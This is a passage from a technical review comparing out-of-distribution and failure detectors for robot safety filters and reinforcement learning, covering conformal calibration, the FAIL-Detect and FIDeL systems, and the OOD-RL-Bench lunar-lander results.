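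Conformal calibration does not remove the curse of dimensionality either. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a version that uses the same samples for the kernel estimate and the threshold. Each sample's own kernel raises its estimated density, so the method subtracts that contribution from the threshold. In high dimensions, most samples have no close neighbours, and nearly all of their estimated density comes from their own kernels. The threshold then falls to about zero, and the method accepts every possible input, which satisfies the false-alarm guarantee but detects no anomalies.

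### Filters and failure detectors on robots

The car experiment by Seo and colleagues, in which density did almost as well as disagreement, had only three underlying state variables, although the world model learned from images. The average accuracies reported earlier also don't show how the errors differed. The filter based on the density of the predicted state alone mistook 44% of unsafe states for safe, compared with 13% for the density of state and action together and 5% for disagreement.

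The threshold mattered more than the choice of score. Raising the calibrated threshold for disagreement by 0.3 made the filter miss 57% of unsafe states instead of 5%. Lowering it by the same amount made the filter reject 15% of safe states instead of 7%. Conformal calibration happened to find a good balance here, but its guarantee covers only the familiar data.

The block-pulling task is more complex, and there density gave less benefit:

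| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Known failures and disagreement, noise removed | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and disagreement, noise included | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding density lowered the success rate slightly, because unfinished attempts rose more than failures fell. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling likelihood in a high-dimensional latent space. The score that did not separate noise from lack of knowledge had the lowest failure rate, but it achieved this by intervening in half of the robot's actions. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The filter with the disagreement score prevented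 more of these collapses than the one based only on recorded failures.

Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about density. Their system, FAIL-Detect, monitors robots trained by imitation and needs no examples of failure. It condenses the policy's observations and actions into a score for each step, then sets the alarm threshold by conformal calibration. Learned scores were the most consistently effective of those they compared, particularly a new density estimate based on flow matching, which trains a network to move samples gradually from one distribution to another.

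The two results do not necessarily conflict. FAIL-Detect scores what the robot has observed, while the filter has to score futures predicted by a world model, and a wrong prediction may still resemble the training data. The tasks and density models also differ. An alarm has less to do, because it only has to detect a failure, not find an action that avoids it.

Later systems add information that density lacks. The surgical study detects failures by comparing a world model's predictions with what happens next. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) presents FIDeL, which compares each observation with stored expert demonstrations and flags those beyond a conformal threshold. A vision-language model then discards anomalies it classifies as harmless, such as an irrelevant change in the scene.

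This addresses the gap between unfamiliar and dangerous, but it can also increase the number of missed failures. The vision-language model can only remove alarms, so any limit on false alarms still holds, but the number of missed failures cannot fall.

### Benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar situations

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) was an early comparison of three uncertainty methods. It tested them by changing the physical parameters of simple environments and corrupting the images in visual ones. Ensembles detected the changes best, and their performance varied least between environments.

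*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors, including a kernel density estimate, on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. The lander has eight state variables and was controlled by a trained policy that lands it reliably. Each detector learned from 30 normal runs of at most 500 steps. There were 20 further runs for each kind of fault, with the fault beginning at step 166.

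The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a step after the fault scores higher than a normal step from the same point in a run. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over all nine faults for the five detectors with the highest AUROC. The false-alarm column is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones. The delay uses each detector's own threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

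| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a learned dynamics model | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a window of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |

Kernel density came third, slightly ahead of ensemble disagreement, but it flagged 61% of normal steps, which would make a controller unusable. The dynamics model had the best AUROC of these five, but its alarms were the slowest because its threshold was the highest score it had given to any normal transition held out from training. A high AUROC is of little use if the threshold delays the alarm until after a crash.

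Performance varied widely between faults, which the averages do not show. Density was the best detector of two faults that lead to unusual states. When the sensor readings suddenly shifted and became more variable, it had an AUROC of 0.997 and raised false alarms on 0.6% of steps. For a stuck engine control, its AUROC was 0.919, but catching 95% of the faulty steps meant also flagging 51% of normal ones.

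Other faults leave each individual state looking normal. When sensor readings are delayed by up to ten steps, each reading is still one that the lander could have produced, and only a comparison with recent actions reveals the fault. The dynamics model detected this fault best, with an AUROC of 0.697. Changes in the dynamics that occurred only when the main engine fired were even harder to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.636. A density score will miss such faults even in a problem with only eight state variables and plenty of data.

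Window statistics detected sensor noise, missing readings and scrambled readings best, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for each. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already proposed a detector that uses such features.

Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of the benchmark, not a general ranking, because they come from one environment and one policy. Their check for false patterns is useful more widely. They scored undisturbed runs as if a fault had begun at step 166. A detector based on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate had an AUROC of 0.81 on these runs, even though they contained no fault, because its scores rose over time. In the fair comparison, with normal steps from the same point in a run, its AUROC dropped to 0.54.

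The density score drifted the other way. Its AUROC on undisturbed runs was 0.38, so it tended to rate later steps as more familiar than earlier ones. This is probably because the lander is often standing still on the ground by then, and that state makes up much of the training data, as Crash did in the vehicle's logs.
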